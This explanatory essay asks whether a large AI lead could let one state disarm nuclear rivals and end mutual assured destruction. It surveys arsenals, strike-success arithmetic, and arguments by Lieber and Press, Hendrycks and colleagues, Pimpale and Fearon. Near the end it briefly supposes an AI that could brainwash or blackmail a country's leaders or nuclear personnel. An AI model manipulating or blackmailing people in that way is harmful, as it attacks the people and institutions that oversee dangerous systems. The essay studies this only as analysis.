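# Could an AI lead end mutual assured destruction and give one state a strategic monopoly on power?

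## What mutual assured destruction rests on, and what a strategic monopoly would be

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two nuclear powers can devastate the other even after being struck first. It is a military balance that can exist whether or not either government adopts it as a policy. While it holds, a nuclear attack by either side is close to suicide, so even a richer and more technically advanced state has to treat a weaker nuclear rival with care. Some writers on advanced AI argue that this restraint could end. A state far enough ahead in AI might learn to find its rivals' hidden weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down any missiles that were launched, and it could then dictate terms. Whether that is plausible depends on how nuclear forces survive an attack.

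### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making the likely harm to it exceed the likely gain. In the nuclear case it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an opening nuclear attack (a first strike) and still retaliate with devastating force. Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology competition with China at the White House, calls a secure second strike the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack. Forty warheads on a submarine that nobody can find deter better than a thousand on one airfield, where a single attack could destroy them all.

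MAD leaves plenty of room for rivalry. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lalwani's co-author, argues in the same interview that nuclear weapons limit how far one state can coerce another. Below that limit, economic and conventional military strength count as they always did. On matters a nuclear state regards as vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government, the outcome depends more on which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war. He gives the example of Russia, which Washington cannot push very far on the issues Moscow cares about most, even though he puts Russia's economy at about a fifteenth of America's. An AI lead would be a large advantage either way, but it would be a new kind of advantage only if it removed this limit.

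MAD may not be the only reason great powers have not fought each other since 1945. In *The Third Nuclear Age*, Rose (2026) argues that nuclear weapons made war more dangerous and that states also had more to gain from peace under the American-led order of trade and alliances. If he is right, the end of mutual vulnerability would remove one of two reasons for peace, though it is the one that directly affects states outside the alliance system.

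A state that wants to escape MAD has to target an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities, which strategists call counterforce. The most ambitious version is the disarming first strike, a surprise attack that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the harm those weapons could do without necessarily eliminating it. The difference matters throughout the debate over AI because a technology can be very good for damage limitation and still fall well short of making a disarming strike possible.

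### Why states spread their weapons across platforms

Nuclear states put long-range weapons on land, under the sea and in the air. Each kind of platform survives in a different way and has its own weakness.

Land-based missiles sit in silos or on trucks. A silo is a hardened underground tube at a fixed place that satellites can photograph. Silos are protected by their concrete and their number, since an attacker has to use at least one accurate warhead on each. The trucks, called mobile launchers, can fire the missiles they carry and survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China have mobile launchers. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways.

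Missile submarines survive by staying hidden, and most analysts regard them as the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. A few submarines also carry much of the arsenal. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that an American submarine can carry 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, so one submarine that escaped an attack could fire 80 to 100 warheads. But submarines can also be used for a first strike, because a missile fired from close to its target arrives much sooner than one fired from another continent.

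Commanders can order bombers into the air when a warning comes and recall them later, which they can't do with missiles. But bombers are easy to hit on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda put the fleet at about 60 afterwards, down from about 67. A country with no nuclear weapons had reduced one part of the world's largest nuclear arsenal, though the loss had little effect on Russia's overall deterrent.

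A state that mixes platforms is less vulnerable to any single breakthrough. A better way of finding submarines would not help an attacker destroy silos, and a better way of tracking missile trucks would not help at sea. How much states hedge depends on money and geography as much as doctrine. The United States, Russia and China all field a triad of land, sea and air forces. Britain relies on submarines alone, so a method of finding them would threaten its entire deterrent.

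### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these states held about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026, of which about 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The table gives the estimates by state. All are approximate, especially those for North Korea and Israel.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Main forces and posture |
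|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 land-based intercontinental missiles in silos and on trucks, 13 missile submarines, about 60 bombers; part of the force on high alert |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 silo-based missiles, 14 missile submarines, 65 nuclear-capable bombers; part of the force on high alert |
| China | 620 | about 34 | Silos, mobile launchers, 6 missile submarines, 20 bombers; most warheads in storage |
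| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines, about 50 aircraft |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines, one always at sea with about 40 warheads |
| India | 190 | about 12 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, a young submarine force; most warheads in storage |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Aircraft and land-based missiles; warheads in storage |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Aircraft, land-based missiles, possibly submarine-launched cruise missiles; neither confirms nor denies |
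| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Mostly land-based missiles |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Washington and Moscow have kept missiles at this readiness for decades because the side that fires first could destroy several enemy missiles with each one it launches, and both sides know this in a crisis. A single missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and so threaten up to ten silos. One response is launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. This makes a disarming strike harder, since the attacker has to find the missiles and destroy them before they are launched. It also risks retaliating against an attack that is not happening, so both countries require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor.

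China's nuclear force has changed the most, and it is the one writers on AI usually have in mind. China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, including about 320 in new silo fields, though the Pentagon's 2025 assessment was that only a little over 100 of those silos held missiles. It has far fewer warheads than either country. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the number at about 600 in July, slightly under the SIPRI figure from an overlapping team, and the difference gives an idea of how precise such estimates are. China has long kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, but it now appears to be moving some of its force towards launch on warning. According to the Pentagon, its satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within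 three to four minutes. Beijing still says that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and repeated this in November 2025.

No treaty has capped American and Russian strategic weapons, the two largest arsenals, since New START expired in February 2026. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges had largely stopped in 2023, so its expiry changed less in practice than in law.

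Official American thinking in 2026 is some way from seeking the ability to disarm a major power. In August the Pentagon was preparing new guidance on nuclear use that would put more weight on limited, regional options. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the review behind it would also give less weight to damage limitation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Some congressional staff objected strongly. In November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms-control talks, and Putin remarked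 that nobody would be forced to comply. Such statements show that the three governments speak as if mutual vulnerability holds, but they would not stop one of those governments from exploiting a way out of it.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

The phrase "strategic monopoly" comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, an AI-safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up every later military invention, and it sorts the resulting advantages into two tiers.

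Subnuclear dominance is overwhelming military or coercive superiority that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. A state with it could project power widely and subdue adversaries, but would still face the upper bound that Winter-Levy describes. A strategic monopoly on power is one state's complete dominance after the nuclear balance has been overturned. A state does not have a strategic monopoly if a rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, however strong the state is in other respects.

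In the paper's wording, a strategic monopoly, the upper tier, "would" upend the nuclear balance and "could" establish complete dominance. The first claim is part of the definition. The second is a weaker claim, a prediction about what follows once rivals cannot retaliate. It needs its own argument, because a state that can threaten its rivals without fear of retaliation does not yet govern them.

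Two older ideas are closely related. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete domination. This is broader than the nuclear question, because the holder might be a company or an AI system as well as a state, and might win through economics, persuasion or a weapon nobody has thought of yet. Nuclear primacy is a much narrower idea. It means the ability to disarm a nuclear rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press used the term in 2006, with no reference to superintelligence, when they argued that the United States was close to having it against Russia.

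Primacy is a relation between two countries, so a state could have it over North Korea while remaining entirely vulnerable to Russia. To hold a strategic monopoly, a state would need something like primacy over every nuclear rival able to do it serious harm, all within the same period, and would then need to turn that into control. A decisive strategic advantage might not require primacy at all, if there were a way to dominate nuclear states without disarming them.

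### Three ways a second strike could fail

To retaliate, a state needs weapons that survive the attack, someone who can order their use and get the order through, and missiles that reach their targets. Lalwani describes three ways to defeat retaliation. An attacker could destroy the weapons, which requires locating every submarine and mobile launcher. It could block the order by disabling nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, command posts and links through which leaders detect attacks and order nuclear use. Or it could intercept the missiles in flight. The Arms Control Association divides damage limitation in the same way, into destroying enemy forces on the ground, disabling them by other means, and intercepting them in the air, so this division is not unique to writing about AI.

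It is tempting to take the three routes one at a time, find that each falls short of perfection, and conclude that deterrence is safe. But partial successes multiply. Suppose that an attack destroys a fraction *d* of a rival's *N* warheads, that disruption of command keeps a fraction *b* of the survivors from launching, and that defences intercept a fraction *i* of those that launch. The number that arrive is then

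N × (1 − d) × (1 − b) × (1 − i).

If a state has 600 warheads, about the size of China's stockpile, and *d* is 90 per cent while *b* and *i* are 50 per cent each, 15 warheads, or 2.5 per cent, get through. None of those rates would disarm the state on its own, and two are mediocre. Fifteen nuclear explosions would still be an unprecedented catastrophe, and how much damage a leader would accept is a separate question. The combination especially helps missile defence, because a system that 600 warheads would overwhelm might cope with 60.

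The multiplication can also underestimate retaliation, because it treats the three fractions as fixed. An attack on command links might prompt a government to launch early, before the strike on its weapons could destroy them. A commander who had lost contact with the capital might also have standing orders to fire.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

The first route is difficult because the attacker needs every attempt to succeed. If a rival has *n* weapons and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is *pⁿ* and the expected number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*). The values of *p* below are illustrative and generous to the attacker.

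| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 submarines | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Both groups together | as above | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An attacker that is 99 per cent sure of hitting each of 100 trucks will probably miss at least one. To be 99 per cent sure of hitting all 100, it needs to be about 99.99 per cent sure of each, which means cutting its failure rate per truck a hundredfold.

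These targets resemble a real force. China has six missile submarines, and Kristensen and Korda's tables list 132 launchers for its road-mobile intercontinental missiles. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all 132 would be 0.27, or 0.20 with the submarines included. It would also face the silos and some 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and Korda think about a third of these launchers have a nuclear role, and an attacker worried about its bases and allies in Asia could not easily tell which.

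Counting surviving platforms also hides how many missiles each one carries. A Chinese submarine carries 12, so an expected 0.3 surviving submarines means 3.6 surviving missiles, compared with one for the 100 trucks. In one respect the attacker's task is easier in reality than in the model, because six submarines are rarely all at sea and a submarine in port is as exposed as a bomber on a runway.

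The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which overstates the chance that at least one survives. An attacker would look for most of its targets with the same sensors and software. If the method works, it will tend to work everywhere, and if the rival has found a way to fool it, many weapons may survive together. In the extreme case, where all 100 launchers share one fate, a 0.99 chance of destroying each is also a 0.99 chance of destroying all of them, with a 0.01 chance that every one survives. The expected number of survivors is still one.

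A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the attacker's system has a 95 per cent chance of working as designed, destroying each launcher with probability 0.999, and a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw that lowers this probability to 0.82. The average is still 0.99, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 0.37 to about 0.86. If the flaw is present, around 18 launchers survive instead of one or two. In general, when *p* is uncertain, the average of *pⁿ* is at least as large as the *n*th power of the average *p*.

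So *pⁿ* cannot by itself show that a disarming strike is hopeless, because it assumes independence, and an AI system that solved the search problem in general would be a common cause that breaks that assumption. But the attacker has to estimate that 5 per cent before the war. Years of successful tracking in peacetime would provide little evidence about a flaw that appears only when the rival disperses its launchers and switches on the decoys it has been saving.

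## The case that a large AI lead could end mutual vulnerability

Lieber and Press argued in 2006, before the current interest in AI, that better missiles had already brought the United States close to escaping mutual vulnerability. Writers on AI have adopted much of their reasoning and added that a state with a large enough AI lead could build the capabilities it still lacked before its rivals had time to respond.

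### The 2006 model

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, modelled an American surprise attack on Russia. They treated Russia as the hardest case because it had the largest arsenal after America's. Analysts had used the same kind of probability model during the Cold War to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. But Lieber and Press found that the United States could conceivably destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons.

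In the scenario, 2,890 American warheads attack 799 targets, about 3.6 per target. Russia's submarines are in port, its mobile launchers are in their garrisons and its bombers sit on a few runways, while the United States readies its whole force without Moscow noticing. Russia then fails to launch anything before the first warheads land. Russian forces were in poor repair at the time, so parts of this were more plausible than they sound. But Lieber and Press acknowledged that the attack depended heavily on surprise, and they thought it would probably fail against a Russian force already on alert.

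Three scholars responded to the article in the same journal, and *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) prints their letters with the authors' reply. James Wirtz objected that the model's assumptions produced its result, because assuming that Russia cannot launch in time already gives the United States a first-strike capability. He also argued that although surprise is possible in quiet times, no president would then have a good reason to gamble. A president might have a reason in a crisis, but by then both sides would probably have sent submarines to sea and moved their missile trucks out of garrison.

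Wirtz also argues that after firing nearly all its strategic weapons at Russia, the United States might be weaker than Britain, France or China until it could rebuild. A state that wants a strategic monopoly therefore has to keep enough weapons in reserve for its other nuclear rivals, or disarm all its rivals at once.

The other two letters questioned whether primacy matters. Tom Sauer thought one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough for deterrence, since he could hardly imagine a stake worth losing a major American city. Jeffrey Lantis pointed out that the United States already had primacy over Iran and North Korea but had not been able to stop either country's nuclear programme. Lieber and Press answered that none of the three had questioned their finding that a disarming strike was possible. That reply seems too generous to their own work, because Wirtz's complaint about the assumptions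 bears on the finding.

Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, accepted more of the technical argument than most critics did. From 1992 the United States had deployed submarine missiles that were accurate enough to destroy silos and could arrive before Moscow could detect them, decide and fire. The model's assumption that Russia could not launch on warning was therefore reasonable. But Blair and Chen put the American margin at between seconds and a few minutes, and they thought it would be foolhardy for a real government to rely on it. Even when a model shows that a disarming strike is likely to succeed, the leader who has to order it needs something much closer to certainty.

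They also doubted that Washington had ever set out to disarm Russia. Cold War planners set an aggressive goal of destroying 70 to 90 per cent of the targets in each category, but they regarded 100 per cent as unrealistic. The Pentagon also denied seeking a first-strike capability. According to Safranchuk (2006) in *Beyond MAD*, commentators in Russia dismissed the article's logic and methods and called it irresponsible.

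### Accuracy, sensors and time

A decade later, Lieber and Press (2016) broadened the argument in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*. Instead of "nuclear primacy", they wrote that Washington wanted "strategic primacy", the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces with every available means, including missile defence, submarine hunting, cyber operations and conventional precision weapons. This version suits the AI argument much better, because AI might improve all of these at once.

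In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) describe how better accuracy makes hardened silos easier to destroy, better sensors make hidden weapons easier to find, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer targets.

The evidence is strongest for improvements in accuracy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed three warheads at each of 200 silos, and the warheads failed independently, about 151 silos would survive on average at the 1985 rate and 0.2 at the 2017 rate. This change did not require AI, and it turned silos from a fairly safe place to keep missiles into a fairly dangerous one, unless their owner launches early.

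The case is weaker for hidden weapons. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Lieber and Press list improvements since then in radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing speed. They also note that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War, which shows that submarines are not inherently safe. But the list of better instruments doesn't show how often searches now succeed, and states have also become better at hiding their weapons. Lieber and Press still call finding mobile forces a major challenge, and they concede that a state can deploy its arsenal in ways that protect it. They conclude that protecting an arsenal will get harder, especially for weaker countries.

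One of Lieber and Press's forecasts has held up badly. In 2006 they expected the balance to keep moving in America's favour, partly because China was modernising so slowly. Sauer put China's arsenal at the time at 80 to 130 weapons, only 30 of which could reach another continent. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) described China as on course to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to about 700 within a few years. Whatever its reasons, China was a rich country with a vulnerable arsenal, and it made that arsenal much less vulnerable.

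It took China well over a decade, though. Strategists call such a period, when one side's new capability has outrun the other's countermeasures, a window of vulnerability. The United States did not exploit this one. The AI argument is that a state leading in AI could open a much wider window and exploit it within a few years.

### Superintelligence and the list of superweapons

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on superintelligence speeding up military innovation in this way. They write that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison shows how large a gap they have in mind, but it leaves out the hard problem of retaliation, since the Aztecs had no way to strike back at Spain.

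The paper lists several possible "superweapons". A cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones would all leave nuclear deterrence intact. Others would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A "transparent ocean" would reveal the position of its submarines, and AI might locate every mobile launcher. A "fog of war machine" would confuse the rival with elaborate deceptions, and an anti-missile system might eliminate its ability to strike back. The list also includes "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can foresee yet.

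The paper gives little argument that AI could produce these weapons. It doesn't explain the electromagnetic devices or the drones. It spends about a sentence on each of the four weapons that would threaten a second strike, describing what the weapon would do to a rival but not how AI would make it work, what it would cost or how the rival might counter it. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the general claim about innovation.

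That claim deserves to be taken seriously. Weapons research consists largely of people thinking, and if a state could suddenly run millions of better thinkers on computers, programmes that used to take decades might take years. Someone who believes this doesn't need to predict which weapon will come first, but that also makes the claim hard to test. It gives us good reason to worry about surprises, but little reason to be confident that AI will overcome any particular obstacle, such as the difficulty of seeing through several hundred metres of seawater.

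Wang was running Scale AI when the paper appeared, so at least one head of an AI company has publicly endorsed the view that AI could overturn the nuclear balance.

### Six requirements and what they cost

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more concrete argument that does not depend on superintelligence. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he starts from six things an attacker must achieve together. His central claim is that physics allows all six and that expense has kept them out of reach.

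| Requirement | Why it has been difficult | What Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The defender can fire before the attack lands | Faster-arriving weapons and ways to reduce confidence in warnings |
| Find and destroy submarines | They are very hard to detect and track | Large satellite constellations and underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They move and hide when on alert | The same satellites |
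| Destroy all silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | Greater accuracy |
| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in space |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons | Leaders expected tens of millions of deaths | Accurate low-yield weapons that kill far fewer people |

Of these, he expects the biggest changes in submarines, missile defence and the nuclear taboo. The claim about cost fits missile defence best. It fits submarines less well, because some of the difficulty there does look like physics. He says radar can detect their wakes only in certain conditions and lasers need clear weather. The claim fits the taboo worst, because moral revulsion is not an expense, and he has to treat it as an engineering problem about the size of warheads.

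The next step is for AI to learn to do most of the intellectual work in aerospace, from design and systems integration to compliance paperwork. Pimpale admits that AI assistance is mature only in software. He expects other kinds of engineering to follow because AI abilities in different fields have tended to improve at similar rates, and because AI companies have begun training models on electrical engineering. Aerospace also involves less manual work than it appears to. In an index that the computer scientist Edward Felten and his co-authors published in 2021, aerospace manufacturing is in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. The index measures how much of an industry's work AI might affect, not how much cheaper AI would make a satellite.

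From this he concludes that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Only the leader would get this saving, since its rivals would lack the same AI. The leader could then afford several giant projects at once, each aimed at a different requirement. A rival that built more weapons to keep its deterrent would spend more on each one than the leader spent on neutralising it.

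Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a scenario set sometime between 2032 and 2038, in which AI can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming. He compares these systems to the digital co-workers described by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, though that prediction is about labour, not deterrence. In this scenario, only the United States and China are plausible attackers. He estimates that once one of them has a sufficient lead in AI, it would need two to five years to be able to disarm its rivals.

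Pimpale deliberately does not specify how large a lead would be sufficient. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap were the same in 2035, Chinese costs would start to fall seven months after American ones, long before the United States had finished building anything. For only the leader to benefit from lower costs, the lead has to last about as long as the construction. He thinks it might, because better AI helps develop the next generation of AI, which could widen the lead, and because countries may guard their secrets more closely than companies do now.

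Pimpale considers two ways of using the lead. The attacker could prepare in secret and strike in peacetime, when most launchers are in garrison and only a few submarines are at sea. He regards this as technically the easiest option. But it is essentially the 2006 scenario, and Wirtz's dilemma applies to it, because the attack is easiest when there is least reason to risk it. Alternatively, the leader could build in the open and hope that its rivals give in without a fight. That might kill no one, but it would give the rivals years to work on countermeasures, which Pimpale acknowledges are usually easier to maintain than defences. He replies that the side with better AI would also produce its counter-countermeasures faster.

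### From automated design to cheap hardware

Most of this argument depends on a tenfold fall in cost. Pimpale argues for such a fall using the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration, sales and legal work take another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of revenues, which covers the technicians, production engineers, materials and bought-in parts needed to produce and deliver what the companies sell.

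Suppose that AI makes a share *a* of total costs cheaper by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest unchanged. Total costs then fall by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

However large *k* becomes, this can never exceed 1/(1 − *a*). If AI did all of the research and administration at both companies for nothing, *a* would be between 0.49 and 0.69, and total costs would fall by a factor of 2.0 to 3.2. A tenfold fall requires *a* to be at least 0.9, so the cost of revenues would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent.

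The difference matters because of the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000, with which the defender would spend a tenth as much as the attacker. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts a tenfold one. His longer essay refers to "orders of magnitude" without giving a number. The table applies different reductions to the same illustration.

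| Fall in the leader's costs | Price of an interceptor | Spent on defence per $1 of missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 |
| Research and administration become free | $3.1–5.1 million | $3.10–5.10 |
| Tenfold, as in the forecast | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold, as in the illustration | $100,000 | $0.10 |

At these hypothetical prices, the leader would reach cost parity under the forecast. A rich enough leader could still sustain an unfavorable cost ratio. If the United States were fifteen times as rich as Russia, it could spend five dollars for every Russian dollar for a long time, but it could not do the same against China.

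Pimpale's best reply is that the cost of revenues includes a lot of hidden intellectual work, both by production engineers and in the research and administration that suppliers charge for in the price of their parts. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. If most aerospace parts are like that, savings would build up along the supply chain, and a tenfold fall in costs is conceivable.

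I expect the star tracker is an unusually favourable example, however. Pimpale explains that star trackers are expensive because manufacturers make so few that each one carries a large share of the cost of research and testing. A state that ordered tens of thousands would greatly lower the price without AI. The same applies to the company accounts, because research is mostly a one-time cost, while the cost-exchange ratio concerns the price of one more weapon. As the production run grows, research accounts for less of that price, and materials, labour and machinery, which AI design affects least, account for more.

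AI could still help by finding designs that are cheaper to make because they use fewer parts, more common materials or looser tolerances. This is probably the strongest form of the cost argument, but we cannot use the accounts of two launch companies to estimate how much it would save.

Physical limits would also slow the work. An interceptor has to hit real targets in flight before a government can rely on it to protect cities, and each failed test means building another interceptor. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research, because the humans running the experiments could not keep pace. Simulation can reduce the number of tests, but it is least reliable for an untried system facing an opponent who is trying to fool it.

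In his longer essay, he envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A country would have to build and launch about 55 a day to finish in five years, or about 137 a day to finish in two. Replacements and time spent on design would raise these rates. The country would need new factories, new suppliers and many more rockets and launch sites, all of which take time to set up even when the design work takes no effort. Pimpale's forecast does not assume any progress in robotics, so people would have to do most of the physical work.

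He also expects China's chances of leading to improve the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, because China has the stronger industrial base for making chips and powering data centres. Industrial strength would matter at least as much for building satellites and interceptors, so the country with the best AI might not be the one best able to turn AI designs into weapons.

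## The case that nuclear deterrence will survive AI superiority

Lieber, Press and Pimpale ask whether an attacker could build the means to disarm a nuclear rival. Many scholars of nuclear strategy doubt that any lead in AI would make this possible. They rely partly on an older theory about how nuclear weapons changed world politics, and partly on the argument that destroying an entire arsenal is harder than preserving some of it.

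### Resolve instead of size

Political scientists such as Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz developed the theory of the nuclear revolution during the Cold War. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the explosive power of nuclear weapons mattered less than a state's new ability to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A country that is losing a conventional war can therefore still devastate the winner.

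The political scientist James Fearon applies the theory to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have needed a great-power ally to survive. Now, he argues, neither America's wealth nor its thousands of extra warheads makes North Korea safe to invade. But the example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006 either, when it relied on its alliance with China and on the artillery within range of Seoul.

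Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. Either side can keep raising the danger until the other decides that the prize isn't worth the risk. Winter-Levy calls this a "balance of nerves" in the 80,000 Hours interview. An AI-driven economic boom would make a country much stronger in a conventional war, but it would not make that country care more about Taiwan than its opponent does. War remains possible, and Fearon thinks it is most likely over places that both sides care about intensely.

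The strong form of the theory implies that a state which can still destroy a few cities deters about as well as one that can destroy hundreds. Winter-Levy describes this as the dominant view among academics, but says that American governments have long disagreed. Supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If they are right, a state that could use AI to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's weapons could accept a greater risk of nuclear war in a confrontation, because it would have less to lose. That would give it an advantage that the strong form of the theory rules out, though not a strategic monopoly.

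### Fearon's argument step by step

Fearon uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so he intends his conclusion to hold even for the most capable of these systems. He begins by setting limits on what such a system could do because, he writes, if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can imagine any threat and no policy is worth discussing.

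He proposes several limits besides physics. AGI could not predict a general's choice if the general made it by tossing a coin in private. It also could not forecast the outcome of very complex processes, such as whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day next year. And a state would still have to fund and build a brilliant weapon design, and get it adopted by military organisations full of people who want different things.

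The first two limits concern prediction, though, and an attacker may only need observation. Choosing a missile truck's next move by coin toss doesn't hide its current position from a satellite that is watching it. The point about organisations is a strong argument against a sudden transformation, but a weaker one against a scenario like Pimpale's, where the leader has several years to build.

Fearon next argues that AGI could undo the nuclear revolution only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely.

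A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. He accepts that a cyberattack might disable a rival's command system, but the damage would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government before the system recovered. A worried state could also isolate its nuclear networks more strictly than it does now.

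He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. A rival could add decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. If missiles stopped working, it could turn to underwater drones or to weapons hidden near their targets in advance. Hiding weapons this way in peacetime would be extremely dangerous for any government, and it would take time to prepare. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, is better evidence for his case. American missile defences are nowhere near able to stop a large Russian attack, yet concern about them appears to have been one reason Russia started work on a weapon that avoids them.

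The weakest point in this argument is that Fearon rejects the two routes separately, although partial successes in each would multiply each other's effect. He does argue that if first strikes became somewhat more effective, the threatened state would take countermeasures. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how fast governments would react rather than a claim about what AGI cannot do.

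He also makes one explicit exception. He admits that he doesn't know what could be done if AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces. He treats this as fanciful, and adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. Mass mind control does seem fanciful. But intelligence services already recruit and blackmail individuals, and an AI that was much better at this could weaken a chain of command without controlling whole populations.

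Fearon concludes that no country needs to panic about another reaching AGI first, at least on military grounds. But he thinks a country that was quick to use AGI in conventional war might seize disputed territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones, and that China might use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

His greatest concern is that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. States have to fear retaliation if they use such weapons, but he writes that among eight billion people, more than one would try to release a deadly pathogen if they could. He also expects more effective propaganda, which would leave societies more divided and less able to act together. In both cases AGI would spread destructive power to more people rather than concentrate it in one state, as a strategic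 monopoly would.

### Succeeding everywhere at once

Lalwani and Winter-Levy reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, but they put more weight on the difference between the attacker's task and the defender's. The attacker has to succeed against the whole arsenal at nearly the same moment, while the defender only has to keep the attacker unsure of success.

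A government can also create doubt cheaply, by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or making its missile trucks drive faster. None of this requires advanced AI, so a country can fall far behind in AI without falling equally far behind in hiding its weapons. Lalwani adds that an attacker could be certain it had found every weapon only if it was also certain it had seen through every countermeasure, including any it had never heard of.

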